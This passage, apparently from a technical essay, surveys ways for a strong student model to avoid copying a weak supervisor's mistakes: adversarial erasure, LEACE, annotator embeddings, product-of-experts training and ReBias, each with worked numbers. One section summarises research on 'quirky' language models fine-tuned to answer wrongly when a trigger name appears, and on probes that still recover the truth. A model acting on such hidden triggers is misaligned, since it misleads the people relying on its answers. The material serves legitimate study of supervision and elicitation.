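They also ran the same network with the adversary switched off, a comparison that Yang and colleagues' results lack. With weighted word counts as input, the adversary raised accuracy from 91% to 94% on spam detection and from 75% to 77% on film reviews, and raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.35 on finding married couples in news articles. With inputs from DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, spam accuracy rose from 86% to 90%, film-review accuracy from 74% to 76%, and F1 on married couples from 0.29 to 0.39. The spam gains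 weren't statistically significant, and neither was the film-review gain with DistilBERT. Still, these results are better evidence than Yang and colleagues' that hiding a supervisor's identity can help when the item reveals it.

The erasure shouldn't be complete, because the supervisor's identity also carries information about the true label. A keyword rule always gives the same label, so knowing which rule was used means knowing the label it gave. Suppose one positive rule and one negative rule are used equally often and are each right 80% of the time. The true share of positive reviews is then 80% under one rule and 20% under the other, a gap of 0.6. If the student's predictions were fully independent of which rule was used, its accuracy could be at most 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70%, which is below the rules' own 80%.

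März and colleagues avoid this with a weight that controls how strongly the adversary acts. The best weight varied between datasets, and they recommend choosing it on a validation set. So although the eraser needs no gold labels, choosing the weight well probably does.

März, Asgari and colleagues (2022) followed up in *XPASC* by measuring how much the trained models relied on words associated with individual rules. They hid one word at a time, recorded how much the prediction changed, and checked whether the influential words were more closely associated with the correct class or with the rule. A stronger adversary reduced reliance on the rules, but the model that relied on them least wasn't necessarily the most accurate.

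According to *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019), the way to check how much identity these adversaries actually remove is to freeze the representation and keep training an adversary on it. Better task scores don't show how much was removed, because a model can improve while the supervisor remains easy to identify.

### Learning who labelled what

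We can give the student the supervisor's identity instead of erasing it, so that the student can separate what one supervisor believes from what is generally true. Several experiments suggest that this information is useful, although they don't all measure usefulness against the truth.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) added the annotator's ID to the input of BERT, a pretrained language model, on three datasets. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, wasn't statistically significant.

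BERT could often recognise the annotators even without the ID. In these datasets, annotators wrote questions or sentences as well as supplying answers, so their style is in the text. BERT's F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for each of the five most productive annotators on CommonsenseQA, but stayed below 0.5 on MNLI, which had 380 annotators. A student can therefore still have access to the annotator's identity after we delete the ID field.

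The same paper also contains the best argument for erasure. When Geva and colleagues tested models on annotators who hadn't contributed to the training data, accuracy on OpenBookQA was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. To check whether the new annotators had written harder questions, the team held out one productive annotator at a time and then moved some of that person's questions into the training set. Accuracy on the remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the models had learned patterns that didn't carry over to other annotators, and the questions weren't inherently hard. On MNLI, adding examples made little difference.

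In a larger study, *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the model a learned vector for each annotator and another summarising that annotator's other labels. On a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, adding both vectors raised the accuracy of BERT's base version from 47% to 65%. However, a prediction counted as correct if it matched that particular annotator's label. This is reasonable for subjective questions, such as which of two jokes is funnier, but for a student with a weak supervisor it would count copying the supervisor's mistakes as success. The gains disappeared for annotators the model hadn't seen, and on the sentiment dataset adding both vectors lowered accuracy for these annotators from 44% to 38%.

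*Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is the most useful test of keeping identity here, because it is scored against expert labels. The data were 5,985 sentences from English news articles, in which 47 crowd annotators marked names. Zhang and colleagues treat each annotator's labels as correct from that annotator's point of view. A vector for each annotator sets the weights of small trainable modules inside BERT, so the same sentence gets a different representation for each annotator. At test time, there is no annotator to imitate, so they use the average of all 47 vectors as a stand-in for an expert.

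This system reached an F1 of 77.95, compared with 74.36 for the same basic model when it ignored identity and 75.28 when it learned from majority votes. A plausible explanation is that annotators' individual habits partly cancel out when averaged. An error that every annotator makes wouldn't cancel out, and neither keeping identity nor erasing it would remove that error.

But a student that keeps the supervisor's identity can use a few gold labels. Zhang and colleagues added expert labels for 1% of the sentences (about 60) and learned a separate vector for the expert. F1 rose to 80.97 with 1% and 84.29 with 5%, while a model trained only on the 5% expert labels scored 79.33. They picked the most informative sentences, so a random 1% might help less. The model had learned most of the task from the crowd labels, and the expert vector only had to capture how an expert differs from the crowd.

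These results don't show whether erasing or keeping identity is better. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the adversary beat a method that gives each worker a vector. Zhang and colleagues gained more over an identity-blind model than Yang and colleagues did, but they used a different language, dataset and pretrained model, and didn't test an adversary. Keeping identity does give us an obvious way to use gold labels, even if we have only a small set.

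### A supervisor's name in the prompt

With language models, the supervisor's identity can be a word in the prompt. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob looks only for negation words such as "not" and "never". Fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 such datasets produced 96 quirky models.

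They wanted to know whether a model still represents the right answer while it is giving Bob's. They trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers that take a model's activations as input, on prompts with Alice's name and then applied them to prompts with Bob's name. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would give Bob's answers, while one that had learned to predict the right answer would still give Alice's.

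Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth. Mallen and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between probes trained on Bob's answers and probes trained on correct ones. In a harder test, they trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best type still recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Probes in later layers were less reliable and sometimes tracked the model's output instead.

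The truth was also about equally easy to read under either name. Probes trained directly on correct answers had an AUROC on hard questions of 0.862 in Bob's prompts and 0.867 in Alice's.

These experiments didn't erase the name, but they suggest that erasing it needn't remove information about the right answer. If Alice and Bob get the same mix of questions, the name doesn't correlate with the right answer, so the accuracy limit after erasure is 100%. The middle layers also seem to represent the right answer in a similar form under both names, so an eraser could remove the name and leave the answer readable.

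If we hide the supervisor's name throughout fine-tuning, the student learns whichever answer is more common in the training data, which may not be the right one. Suppose 60% of the training prompts come from Bob and the rest from Alice. On every question where they disagree, the student sees Bob's answer more often, so his answer fits the labels best. If Alice supplied 60% of the prompts, her answer would fit best instead.

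The effect of erasing the name after fine-tuning is harder to predict, because the model has already learned both ways of answering and its later layers have used the name to choose between them. The model might then give Alice's answers, Bob's answers or a mixture.

If we know that Alice is reliable, we can keep the name and put "Alice" in every prompt. Otherwise, we could find out who is reliable using a few questions with known answers, which could also be used to train a probe for the truth. If the student has only one weak supervisor, Bob, there is no other name to switch to, and erasing his name would leave his mistakes in the labels.

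## What happens if the supervisor's predicted label is erased?

Erasing the weak label is the easiest of the four choices, because every training item already has the weak label that the student trains on. It requires no gold labels, second supervisor or access to the supervisor's activations. But the weak label is also the student's only source of information about the task, so erasing it works against the training objective.

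### Under full independence, better supervisors allow worse students

Suppose yes and no are equally common, and the supervisor is equally reliable on both. If its accuracy is a, then a share a of the items it labels yes are truly yes, and so are a share 1 − a of the items it labels no. Those shares differ by 2a − 1. Each answer covers half of the items, so the general accuracy limit becomes

accuracy ≤ 1 − 0.5 × (2a − 1) = 1.5 − a

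| Supervisor's accuracy | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible student | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 60% | 50% |

A student can beat its supervisor only if 1.5 − a is greater than a, so the supervisor's accuracy, a, must be below 75%. This is the opposite of what we want. A better supervisor's labels match the true labels more often, so erasing them removes more information about the truth.

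In the running example, the supervisor is right 80% of the time. A student whose answers are fully independent of the weak label w can't always answer with the gold label y, because y is correlated with w. One student that reaches the limit answers yes to exactly half of the items the supervisor labels yes and exactly half of those it labels no. Of the 500 items the supervisor labels yes, 400 are truly yes, so the student wrongly rejects 150. Of the 500 it labels no, only 100 are truly yes, so the student wrongly accepts 150. That makes 300 mistakes, or 70% accuracy.

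The student can't reach even 70% without gold labels. If no classifier can predict w from the representation, a student trained on w can't do better than a constant guess.

Full independence doesn't hide the supervisor's mistakes either. He and colleagues prove that when a concept is correlated with the task, a representation independent of the concept can help with the task only if it reveals the concept among items with the same task label. For example, among truly-yes items, the 70% student answers yes to all 100 that the supervisor got wrong, but to only 250 of the 400 that the supervisor got right. Its answers alone no longer reveal the supervisor's label, but combined with the gold label they give some information about where the supervisor was wrong.

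### Linear erasure leaves the truth but nothing to learn it from

The student's representation in the running example is the pair (y, w). LEACE sets the second number to zero and turns the first into y − 0.6w, where 0.6 is the covariance between y and w.

| Value of y − 0.6w | Supervisor answers yes | Supervisor answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Truly yes | 0.4 (400 items) | 1.6 (100 items) |
| Truly no | −1.6 (100 items) | −0.4 (400 items) |

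The sign still matches the true label in every cell, so a linear head trained on gold labels would score 100%. But erasing w has made the average in each column zero, so the remaining number has no covariance with w. A linear head trained on w can therefore do no better than give every item the same score.

Trainable non-linear layers could instead recover w from these four values, as they could recover the hospital from the X-rays. The student would then fit every weak label and score 80%, as it did before the erasure.

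Making the student's features fully independent of the supervisor's predicted label destroys knowledge that no later training can restore. Linear erasure keeps that knowledge but removes the signal a linear head needs to extract it.

Linear erasure looks this good only because the example gives the student a perfect copy of w. LEACE recovers y by subtracting the student's copy of w, so any noise in that copy carries over into the result. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the second number, the only usable score after erasure is y − 0.6w − 0.6 × noise. A head trained on gold labels would then be right about 80% of the time, even though y was available without noise before the erasure.

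In the extreme case, the supervisor's errors are random, the student can't represent them at all, and its representation is just the true label y. Since y covaries with the supervisor's predicted label w, erasing w with LEACE replaces the representation with a constant, and even a head trained on gold labels can only guess.

Ordinary training also does best when the supervisor's errors are random. Burns and colleagues conclude from synthetic experiments that a student that can't predict the supervisor's errors should substantially outperform the supervisor, given enough data. They saw little improvement over the supervisor when the errors were very easy to simulate. Erasing w therefore does the most damage when errors are random, which is when the student needs erasure least.

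*LEACE* also describes an "oracle" version of the eraser that avoids this loss by using the concept's value for each item. It predicts the representation from w by linear regression and subtracts the prediction, which turns y into y − 0.6w even if the student had no representation of w. This preserves the truth, but it inserts the weak label into a representation that didn't contain it. We would also have to run the supervisor on every new item after training.

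### Erasing only part of the label

An obvious compromise is to use an adversary but give it a small weight, λ. The student then minimises its own loss on the weak labels minus λ times the adversary's loss. In this setting, both of them predict w. If they read the same representation and are equally capable, both can reach the same lowest loss, L, and the objective becomes

(1 − λ) × L

For any λ below 1, the student does best by making w as easy to predict as possible, which is what ordinary training does. For any λ above 1, it does best by hiding w completely. No value of λ makes the student keep what is correct in w and drop the errors.

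This argument assumes that training converges, and stopping early can change the result. Suppose we subtract only half of what LEACE would, which leaves the pair (y − 0.3w, 0.5w). A linear head trained to convergence on w doubles the second number and copies the supervisor as before. But if we start the head's weights at zero and take one step of gradient descent on squared loss, each weight moves in proportion to its number's covariance with w. Those covariances are 0.3 and 0.5, so the score is

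0.3 × (y − 0.3w) + 0.5 × 0.5w = 0.3y + 0.16w

This has the same sign as y on every item, so the head scores 100%. Without erasure, the same step gives 0.6y + w, which has the same sign as w, so the head scores 80%.

Partial erasure can therefore work, but only with early stopping or some other regularisation. It is also sensitive to the scale at which the representation stores w. If the representation stored 2w instead of w, removing half of it would leave a score of 0.3y + 0.91w, and the student would copy the supervisor again. We can't use the weak labels to choose how much to erase, because copying the supervisor always fits them better.

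### Adding a few gold labels

If we had some gold labels, we could erase w and train the head on them. But a head trained on a representative sample of gold labels is unlikely to copy the supervisor even without erasure. In the example, this head scores 100% with or without erasure, but erasure reduces the distance between true and false items from 2 to as little as 0.8, or 0.4 for a supervisor that is right 90% of the time.

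Erasure is easier to justify when people can supply gold labels only for easy items, all of which the supervisor also gets right. On those items, y and w are identical, so training on the gold labels can't separate them. The head with the smallest weights uses both equally, and its score, (y + w) / 2, is zero on every item where the supervisor errs. If we erase w before training the head, using an eraser fitted on weak labels for easy and hard items together, only y − 0.6w remains, and the head scores 100% on the hard items as well. This result is derived from a very clean representation, and the noise described above would reduce the benefit. But the method combines plentiful weak labels with the gold labels that people are most likely to have.

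With so few gold labels, we would normally regularise the head, so SPLINCE might do better than LEACE here. But Holstege and colleagues caution that they have no theory of when SPLINCE should do better, and that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

If we have both gold and weak labels for a sample, we can make the erasure more selective. He and colleagues developed a variant of LEACE that removes covariance with the concept only among items that share a task label. In the running example, it turns (y, w) into (y, 0.6y), which contains only the truth, so even a head trained on weak labels would score 100%. They tested it on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the task label and the presence of a chest tube as the concept. It recovered most of the linear task performance that LEACE had lost. In our setting, this variant in effect erases the supervisor's errors, since only they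 make w vary among items with the same gold label. It also needs gold labels, while ordinary LEACE needs only weak ones.

### Erasing what half of the input predicts

The closest experiments are in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a large dataset for this task, accidentally left clues to the label. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis is right 69% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. The classifier's predictions resemble weak labels because they are often right but rely on a shortcut.

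In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) trained an adversary to predict the correct label from a network's encoding of the hypothesis alone, and reversed its gradient so that the encoding would no longer reveal the label. They trained on SNLI and tested on 12 other test sets. The table gives the unmodified network's accuracy and the change in percentage points with the adversary, first over a standard range of weights and then over a stronger one.

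| Test set | Unmodified network | Standard adversary | Stronger adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 25.64 | +1.80 | +10.95 |
| SPR | 52.48 | +6.51 | +6.20 |
| FN+ | 50.87 | +1.61 | +5.44 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 38.50 | +1.99 | +3.08 |
| ADD-ONE-RTE | 66.15 | 0.00 | +2.84 |
| SciTail | 58.14 | −0.47 | +2.68 |
| MPE | 57.65 | +0.45 | +0.95 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 47.57 | +1.67 | +0.62 |
| MNLI, matched | 45.86 | +1.38 | +0.26 |
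| DPR | 49.86 | +1.10 | −0.45 |
| JOCI | 41.50 | +0.24 | −2.21 |
| SNLI-hard | 68.02 | −1.75 | −4.21 |

The standard adversary helped on nine test sets, although most gains were under 2 points. The largest gain was on SPR, whose clues differ greatly from SNLI's, while gains were small on MNLI, which shares many of SNLI's clues. On SNLI's own test set, where the clues still work, accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average. Belinkov and colleagues tuned the adversary's settings on labelled development data, which for most test sets came from the same dataset, so these results depend on having some gold labels for the new task.

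This adversary predicts the same label that the network is learning, the same conflict that makes erasing w self-defeating. It causes less trouble here because the adversary receives only the hypothesis, so the network can still combine the hypothesis with the premise to predict the right label. The training labels also come from people rather than from the shortcut. A student trained by a weak supervisor has neither advantage, since the supervisor usually receives the whole item and supplies the labels.

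A small synthetic experiment in the same paper shows how abruptly an adversary's effect can change. A hypothesis follows from its premise if their first letters match, but in the training data an extra letter "c" also marks every hypothesis that follows. Belinkov and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings for the adversary. The network relied on the "c" when the settings were weak, scoring 50% on test data without it, but scored 100% when they were strong. Only one combination gave a result in between.

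When the network received some labels from the new dataset, the adversary usually still helped on SICK, especially with very few labels. On MNLI, it gave little or no gain over ordinary pretraining on SNLI.

In a companion paper, *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019), Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues tested how much label information the adversary had removed. They froze the hypothesis encoder after adversarial training and trained a new classifier on its output. The new classifier did almost as well as a model trained from scratch on hypotheses alone, so most of the information was still there even though the adversary had failed to predict the label. This incomplete erasure is one likely reason accuracy on SNLI fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%.

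### Discounting the biased prediction

Instead of erasing a biased model's prediction, product-of-experts training combines it with the student's during training, so learning the same prediction again does little to reduce the student's loss. We first train the biased model and freeze it. For each training item, we multiply the biased model's probability for each possible answer by the student's and rescale the products to sum to 1. We train the student using the loss on this combined prediction. After training, we use the student alone.

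In this example, the correct answer to a yes/no item is yes. The student gives yes a probability of 60%, but the biased model gives it only 10%. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for yes and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for no, so the combined probability of yes is 0.06 / 0.42, or 14%. The training signal on the student's score is the gap between this probability and 100%, which is 0.86. If the biased model had given yes 90%, the combined probability would be 0.54 / 0.58, or 93%, and the signal only 0.07. In ordinary training, the signal would be 0.40 in both cases. The training signal is about 12 times as large when the biased model gets the item wrong as when it gets it right.

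Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used a small language model as the biased model without specifying the bias in advance. They trained this weak model, TinyBERT (4 million parameters), and the main model, BERT-base (110 million), on MNLI's human labels. Most of the 1,000 confident mistakes they examined followed one of two known shortcuts, either predicting a contradiction when the hypothesis contains a negation or predicting that the hypothesis follows when it shares many words with the premise. They then tested the main model on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share many words. In half of the pairs, the second shortcut gives the wrong answer.

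| Model | MNLI | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak learner | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Main model, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| Main model, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| Main model, both losses combined | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

Accuracy on the pairs that defeat the shortcut more than doubled, while accuracy on MNLI fell by about 3 points. But discounting a weak model's predictions also discounts the valid information in them. When Sanh and colleagues used a weak learner with 41 million parameters, the main model reached 97% on the pairs that defeat the shortcut but only 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing among three answers. As with the 1.5 − a limit, a more accurate weak model led to a worse student.

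Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, compared discounting with adversarial erasure on questions about images. The biased model was given only the question type, such as "What color is", and the typical answer for each type changed between training and testing. Ordinary training scored 39.2%, and two earlier adversarial methods scored 41.2% and 42.3%. Discounting with a plain product of experts scored 39.9%, below both adversarial methods. The score rose to 48.7% when the student also learned how much weight to give the biased model on each item. Adding a penalty that kept this weight from falling to zero raised the score to 52.1%, but Clark and colleagues tuned that penalty on the test set.

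The plain product assumes that, given the correct answer, the biased model's evidence is independent of the rest of the item. This assumption fails if the student can recognise where the biased model errs, which makes it a concern for strong students. Clark and colleagues built a three-answer task in which a marker showed when the biased model was unreliable. On those items, the student learned to cancel out the biased model's prediction, and gave that model's top answer an average probability of 22.5%, compared with about 33% for a neutral student. Learning how much weight to give the biased model mostly removed the problem.

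None of this works if the weak labels are the only labels. Sanh and colleagues use gold labels to recognise the weak learner's errors. If the supervisor is the biased model and also supplies the training labels, it appears to be right on every item. In the numerical example above, the label would be "no", the combined prediction would already give "no" a probability of 86%, and the remaining training signal would push the student towards "no", which is wrong. Training on the supervisor's most likely answer therefore still teaches the student to copy the supervisor, only more slowly. If we train on the supervisor's full probabilities, the biased model's predictions already match them exactly, so the student does best by giving every answer the same probability.

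A small gold-labelled set avoids this, but the student learns mostly from the few items in it that the supervisor gets wrong. A set of 200 would contain about 40 such items if the supervisor is 80% accurate and 20 if it is 90% accurate. Sanh and colleagues saw the effect of this shortage when they added an artificial clue to the training data. Product-of-experts training was more robust than ordinary training when most examples contained the clue, but its accuracy also fell as the clue became almost always right, because very few examples remained where the clue was wrong.

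## Can the weak model's own activations be the thing to erase?

A weak model turns each item into a vector of activations and computes its label from that vector, so any cue that leads it to a wrong answer must be in the vector. Erasing the whole vector from the student's representation would therefore cover every cue behind the weak model's mistakes, without anyone having to name the cues.

The data are easy to get if we can run the supervisor ourselves. We pass the training items through both models and record both sets of activations for each item. Fitting the eraser requires neither gold labels nor weak labels. But we can't use this method when the supervisor is a person or a model available only through a service that returns text. We could train a small model to imitate a person's labels and erase that model's activations instead. However, the small model may arrive at the same answers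 from different cues, and then the eraser would miss the cues that mislead the person.

### How many directions the eraser removes

*LEACE* extends the formula from categories to vectors of continuous numbers, as long as the loss is squared error. If x is the student's representation and a is the weak model's activations, the eraser P has to satisfy

P Cov(x, a) = 0

Cov(x, a) is now a matrix with one column for each weak activation, and P must send all of these columns to zero. The number of directions it removes is the number of linearly independent columns, which is the rank of the matrix:

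directions removed = rank of Cov(x, a) ≤ the smaller of the two models' widths

One experiment in *LEACE* erased 18 part-of-speech tags, which removed 17 dimensions. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) applies LEACE to 32 continuous features at once, and the fitted erasers have rank 32.

Qwen1.5 0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, has 1,024 activations per layer, and Meta's Llama 3 8B has 4,096, according to their published configurations. If the Qwen model supervises the Llama model, erasing one layer of the supervisor's activations from the student's representation can remove 1,024 directions, a quarter of the total, whereas erasing the weak label removes only one.

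LEACE will almost always remove all 1,024 dimensions, because it also removes chance covariance, as it did with randomly assigned supervisors. With several thousand items, the estimated cross-covariance matrix will have full rank even if the two models have little in common. The number of dimensions removed therefore depends on the supervisor's width, and hardly at all on how much the supervisor has learned or how often it is wrong.

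If the supervisor is as wide as the student and the matrix has full rank, LEACE removes every direction and replaces each representation with the average. No head can then do better than a constant guess, whatever labels we train it on. A narrow supervisor can cause the same problem if we erase several of its layers together. Four layers of the Qwen model have 4,096 activations in total, enough to erase everything in one layer of the Llama model.

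Making the student's representation fully independent of the weak model's activations would remove all information about the item, whatever the width. The activations are a fixed function of the item, and two different texts rarely produce exactly the same vector, so the vector effectively identifies the item. Anything the student computes from the item is therefore also a function of that vector, and a function of the vector can be independent of it only if it is constant.

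### Removing only what the two models share most

The closest published case comes from medicine. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, compare a model of raw patient data with a model of an expert-chosen summary. To find out what the raw data add, they remove the summary's embedding from the raw data's embedding. Exact erasure discards too much for this purpose because it removes any feature that is even weakly present in the summary.

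Their alternative, SCCR, uses canonical correlation analysis. This finds the pair of directions, one in each embedding, whose values correlate most strongly, then the next most correlated pair, and so on. SCCR removes only the directions whose correlation reaches a chosen threshold.

They worked out how each method would change an embedding with a few known factors. The table gives the share of each factor's variance that a linear model can still recover, for an SCCR threshold between 0.3 and 0.7.

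| Factor | Correlation with its counterpart | After exact LEACE | After subtracting a regression | After SCCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly shared | 0.7 | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Weakly shared | 0.3 | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Subtracting a regression is the "oracle" form of erasure from the previous section. It is gentler than LEACE here, but still needs the supervisor at test time.

SCCR separated the factors less cleanly in trained image networks. Afterward, a linear probe recovered 5% of the variance of the strongly shared factor and 71% and 64% of the variance of the two weakly shared ones, but a quadratic probe still recovered 82% of the strongly shared factor's variance. Trainable layers after the erasure could probably recover that factor too.

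Someone also has to set the threshold. Tello Ayala and colleagues suggest the lowest value at which their full model predicts as well as one trained on the raw data alone, and checking this requires correct labels. Their full model also receives the expert embedding alongside what remains of the raw embedding, so its accuracy doesn't measure how useful the remainder is by itself. Doing the same with a student would give the supervisor's activations back to it.

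A good threshold wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that correlation measures how much two models share, not whether the shared part is wrong. Two language models of very different sizes probably both represent a review's topic and, when it is obvious, its sentiment, so SCCR would remove these first. A subtle cue that causes mistakes might have a lower correlation and remain. We could rank the directions by how well they predict the weak label, but that comes close to erasing the weak label. Ranking them by how well they predict the supervisor's errors would be more useful, but finding those errors requires gold labels.

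### The correct evidence goes too

A yes/no classifier usually answers according to the sign of a single number, its logit. The logit ℓ is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations plus a constant, if we record those activations after the model's final normalisation step:

ℓ = u · a + c

So an eraser that removes the covariance with a also removes the covariance with ℓ:

P Cov(x, ℓ) = P Cov(x, a) u = 0

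The same holds for every other weighted sum of the activations. If a linear probe on the weak model's last layer could predict the right answer more accurately than the model's own output does, the eraser would remove that information too. A linear head trained on the weak model's logits would have nothing to learn from, much as it would if the weak label were erased.

Suppose the weak model's last layer holds two numbers, t and b, where t is valid evidence about the answer and b is a misleading cue. Its logit is t + b. The student's representation holds t, b and q, which is further evidence that the weak model lacks. All three are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the correct score for an item is t + q. The table shows how much of the variance in the correct score a linear head trained on gold scores can explain after each erasure.

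| What LEACE erases | What the student has left | Correct score explained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | t, b and q | 100% |
| The misleading cue, b | t and q | 100% |
| The logit, t + b | t − b and q | 75% |
| Both activations | q | 50% |

Erasing the activations removes more useful information than erasing the logit, because it removes everything the weak model represents and not just the combination it uses. The loss could exceed 50%. If the weak model had a third activation containing even a small amount of q, LEACE would remove q too and leave the student with no useful information. Erasing b alone would remove none, but we would have to know that b is the misleading cue.

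This argument doesn't quite cover the weak label, because the label is the sign of the logit and taking a sign isn't linear. Suppose the weak model has only one activation, its logit, which is −3, −1, 1 or 3 equally often. If a number in the student's representation is 1, −3, 3 and −1 in those four cases, respectively, it has no covariance with the logit, so LEACE doesn't change it. But it has a covariance of 1 with the label, so a linear head trained on weak labels would still use it. Adding the label to what LEACE erases fixes this and removes at most one more direction.

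### Penalising dependence on a biased model

Since complete erasure removes so much, we might only discourage the student from resembling the weak model. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method of this kind, called ReBias, for image and video recognition. ReBias trains the main network on correct labels alongside a second network that is biased by design, such as one that sees only tiny patches of an image and so can recognise textures but not shapes. Training penalises the main network when its features depend on the biased network's features.

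The penalty is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence like the one that Obliviator uses for erasure. To compute it for a batch of m images, we measure how similar the main network's features are for every pair of images i and j, which gives a table of similarities F, and do the same for the biased network, which gives G. We subtract the average from each row, multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results:

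HSIC = (1 / (m − 1)²) × Σ Fᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ

The total is high when both networks find the same pairs of images similar. (In training, Bahng and colleagues use a version corrected for small batches.)

If the biased network uses only colour, it treats a red 3 and a red 7 as similar and a red 3 and a blue 3 as different. The penalty pushes the main network to do the reverse, which helps it recognise digits.

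The full objective is

minimise over f: L(f) + λ × max over g of [HSIC(f, g) − λ′ × L(g)]

Here f is the main network, g is the biased one, L is the loss on the task labels, and both weights are 1 in the experiments. Training alternates between the two networks. The main network learns the task while becoming less similar to the biased one, and the biased network learns the same task while becoming more similar to the main one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the main network could copy the biased one exactly by padding the small filters with zeros, so only the penalty discourages this.

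Bahng and colleagues state two conditions for a good class of biased models. The recall condition requires that some model in the class can predict the bias about as well as the input allows. The precision condition requires that the biased models' outputs give no information about the signal (the features that determine the answer) beyond what the bias already gives.

In a toy dataset that met both conditions, each item had one number for the bias and one for the signal, and both predicted the label perfectly in training. An ordinary network scored 55% on test data where the bias no longer predicted the label. ReBias, using a biased network whose only input was the bias number, scored 89%.

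Their main controlled test, Biased MNIST, puts handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit has its own background colour in most training images, while the test colours are random. In *RC2020 Report*, Chakraborty and Das (2021) reran the experiment with the original code and added weaker biases.

| Training images with the matching colour | Ordinary training | ReBias | Ordinary training, rerun | ReBias, rerun |
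|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 22.7% | 10.2% | 21.1% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 64.2% | 48.6% | 62.0% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| 98% | not tested | not tested | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| 95% | not tested | not tested | 96.9% | 96.5% |

Chakraborty and Das describe their results as within 1% of the originals, but at 99.7% bias their ordinary network scored 15 points higher than the original one. This cuts the gain from ReBias from 31 points to 13. The difference isn't surprising, because the original score had a standard error of 12 points. Both teams found that ReBias helps only when the bias is extreme. Once 1% of the training images have the wrong colour, ordinary training does at least as well.

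On photographs from nine ImageNet categories, the biased network saw patches about 43 pixels wide. ReBias raised ordinary accuracy from 90.8% to 91.9%, and accuracy weighted toward unusual combinations of object and texture from 88.8% to 90.5%. Both gains are within the reported standard errors. The improvement was clearer on ImageNet-A, a collection of images that models often get wrong, where accuracy rose from 24.9% to 29.6%. Chakraborty and Das couldn't reproduce these results because training broke down after the first pass through the data. Their hardware limited them to batches of 16 images instead of 128, and the original team confirmed that HSIC needs large batches, so the failure is little evidence about whether the gains are real. But it suggests the method would be awkward for large language models, which often train on small batches because of memory limits.

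For video, the biased network processed frames without combining them over time, so it could recognise a swimming pool but not the movement of swimming. Training used ten types of action, and testing used mime artists, who perform the actions without the usual setting. Accuracy on the mimes rose from 18.9% to 22.4%. On ordinary videos it rose from 54.5% to 55.8%, which is within the error.

### When the biased model also knows the answer

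A weak supervisor's last-layer activations easily meet the recall condition, at least for its own mistakes. The supervisor computes its label from these activations, so they contain all the information about the input that led to a wrong label.

But a useful supervisor can't meet the precision condition. On Biased MNIST, the biased network scores 10% when the colours are random, the same as guessing among ten digits. A student could learn little from a supervisor that did this badly without its shortcuts. If the supervisor is right for good reasons on many items, its activations contain the signal as well as the bias, and penalising dependence on them discourages the student from using either.

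ReBias seems to tolerate some of this. The patch-based network scored 65.9% on the texture-adjusted ImageNet test, where chance is about 11%, and the main network still improved slightly. Part of that score may come from texture, though. Chakraborty and Das note that images grouped under one texture may still differ in finer ways.

The main network also had correct labels, so training rewards it for keeping the signal despite the penalty. In the toy dataset, the signal and the bias explain the labels equally well, so the network can switch from one to the other without doing worse on the task. This is no longer true with weak labels. Where the supervisor is wrong, only its cues predict the label, so a student that switches to the signal fits its training data worse. A stronger penalty could force the switch, but it would also push the student away from the correct evidence it shares with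 the supervisor.

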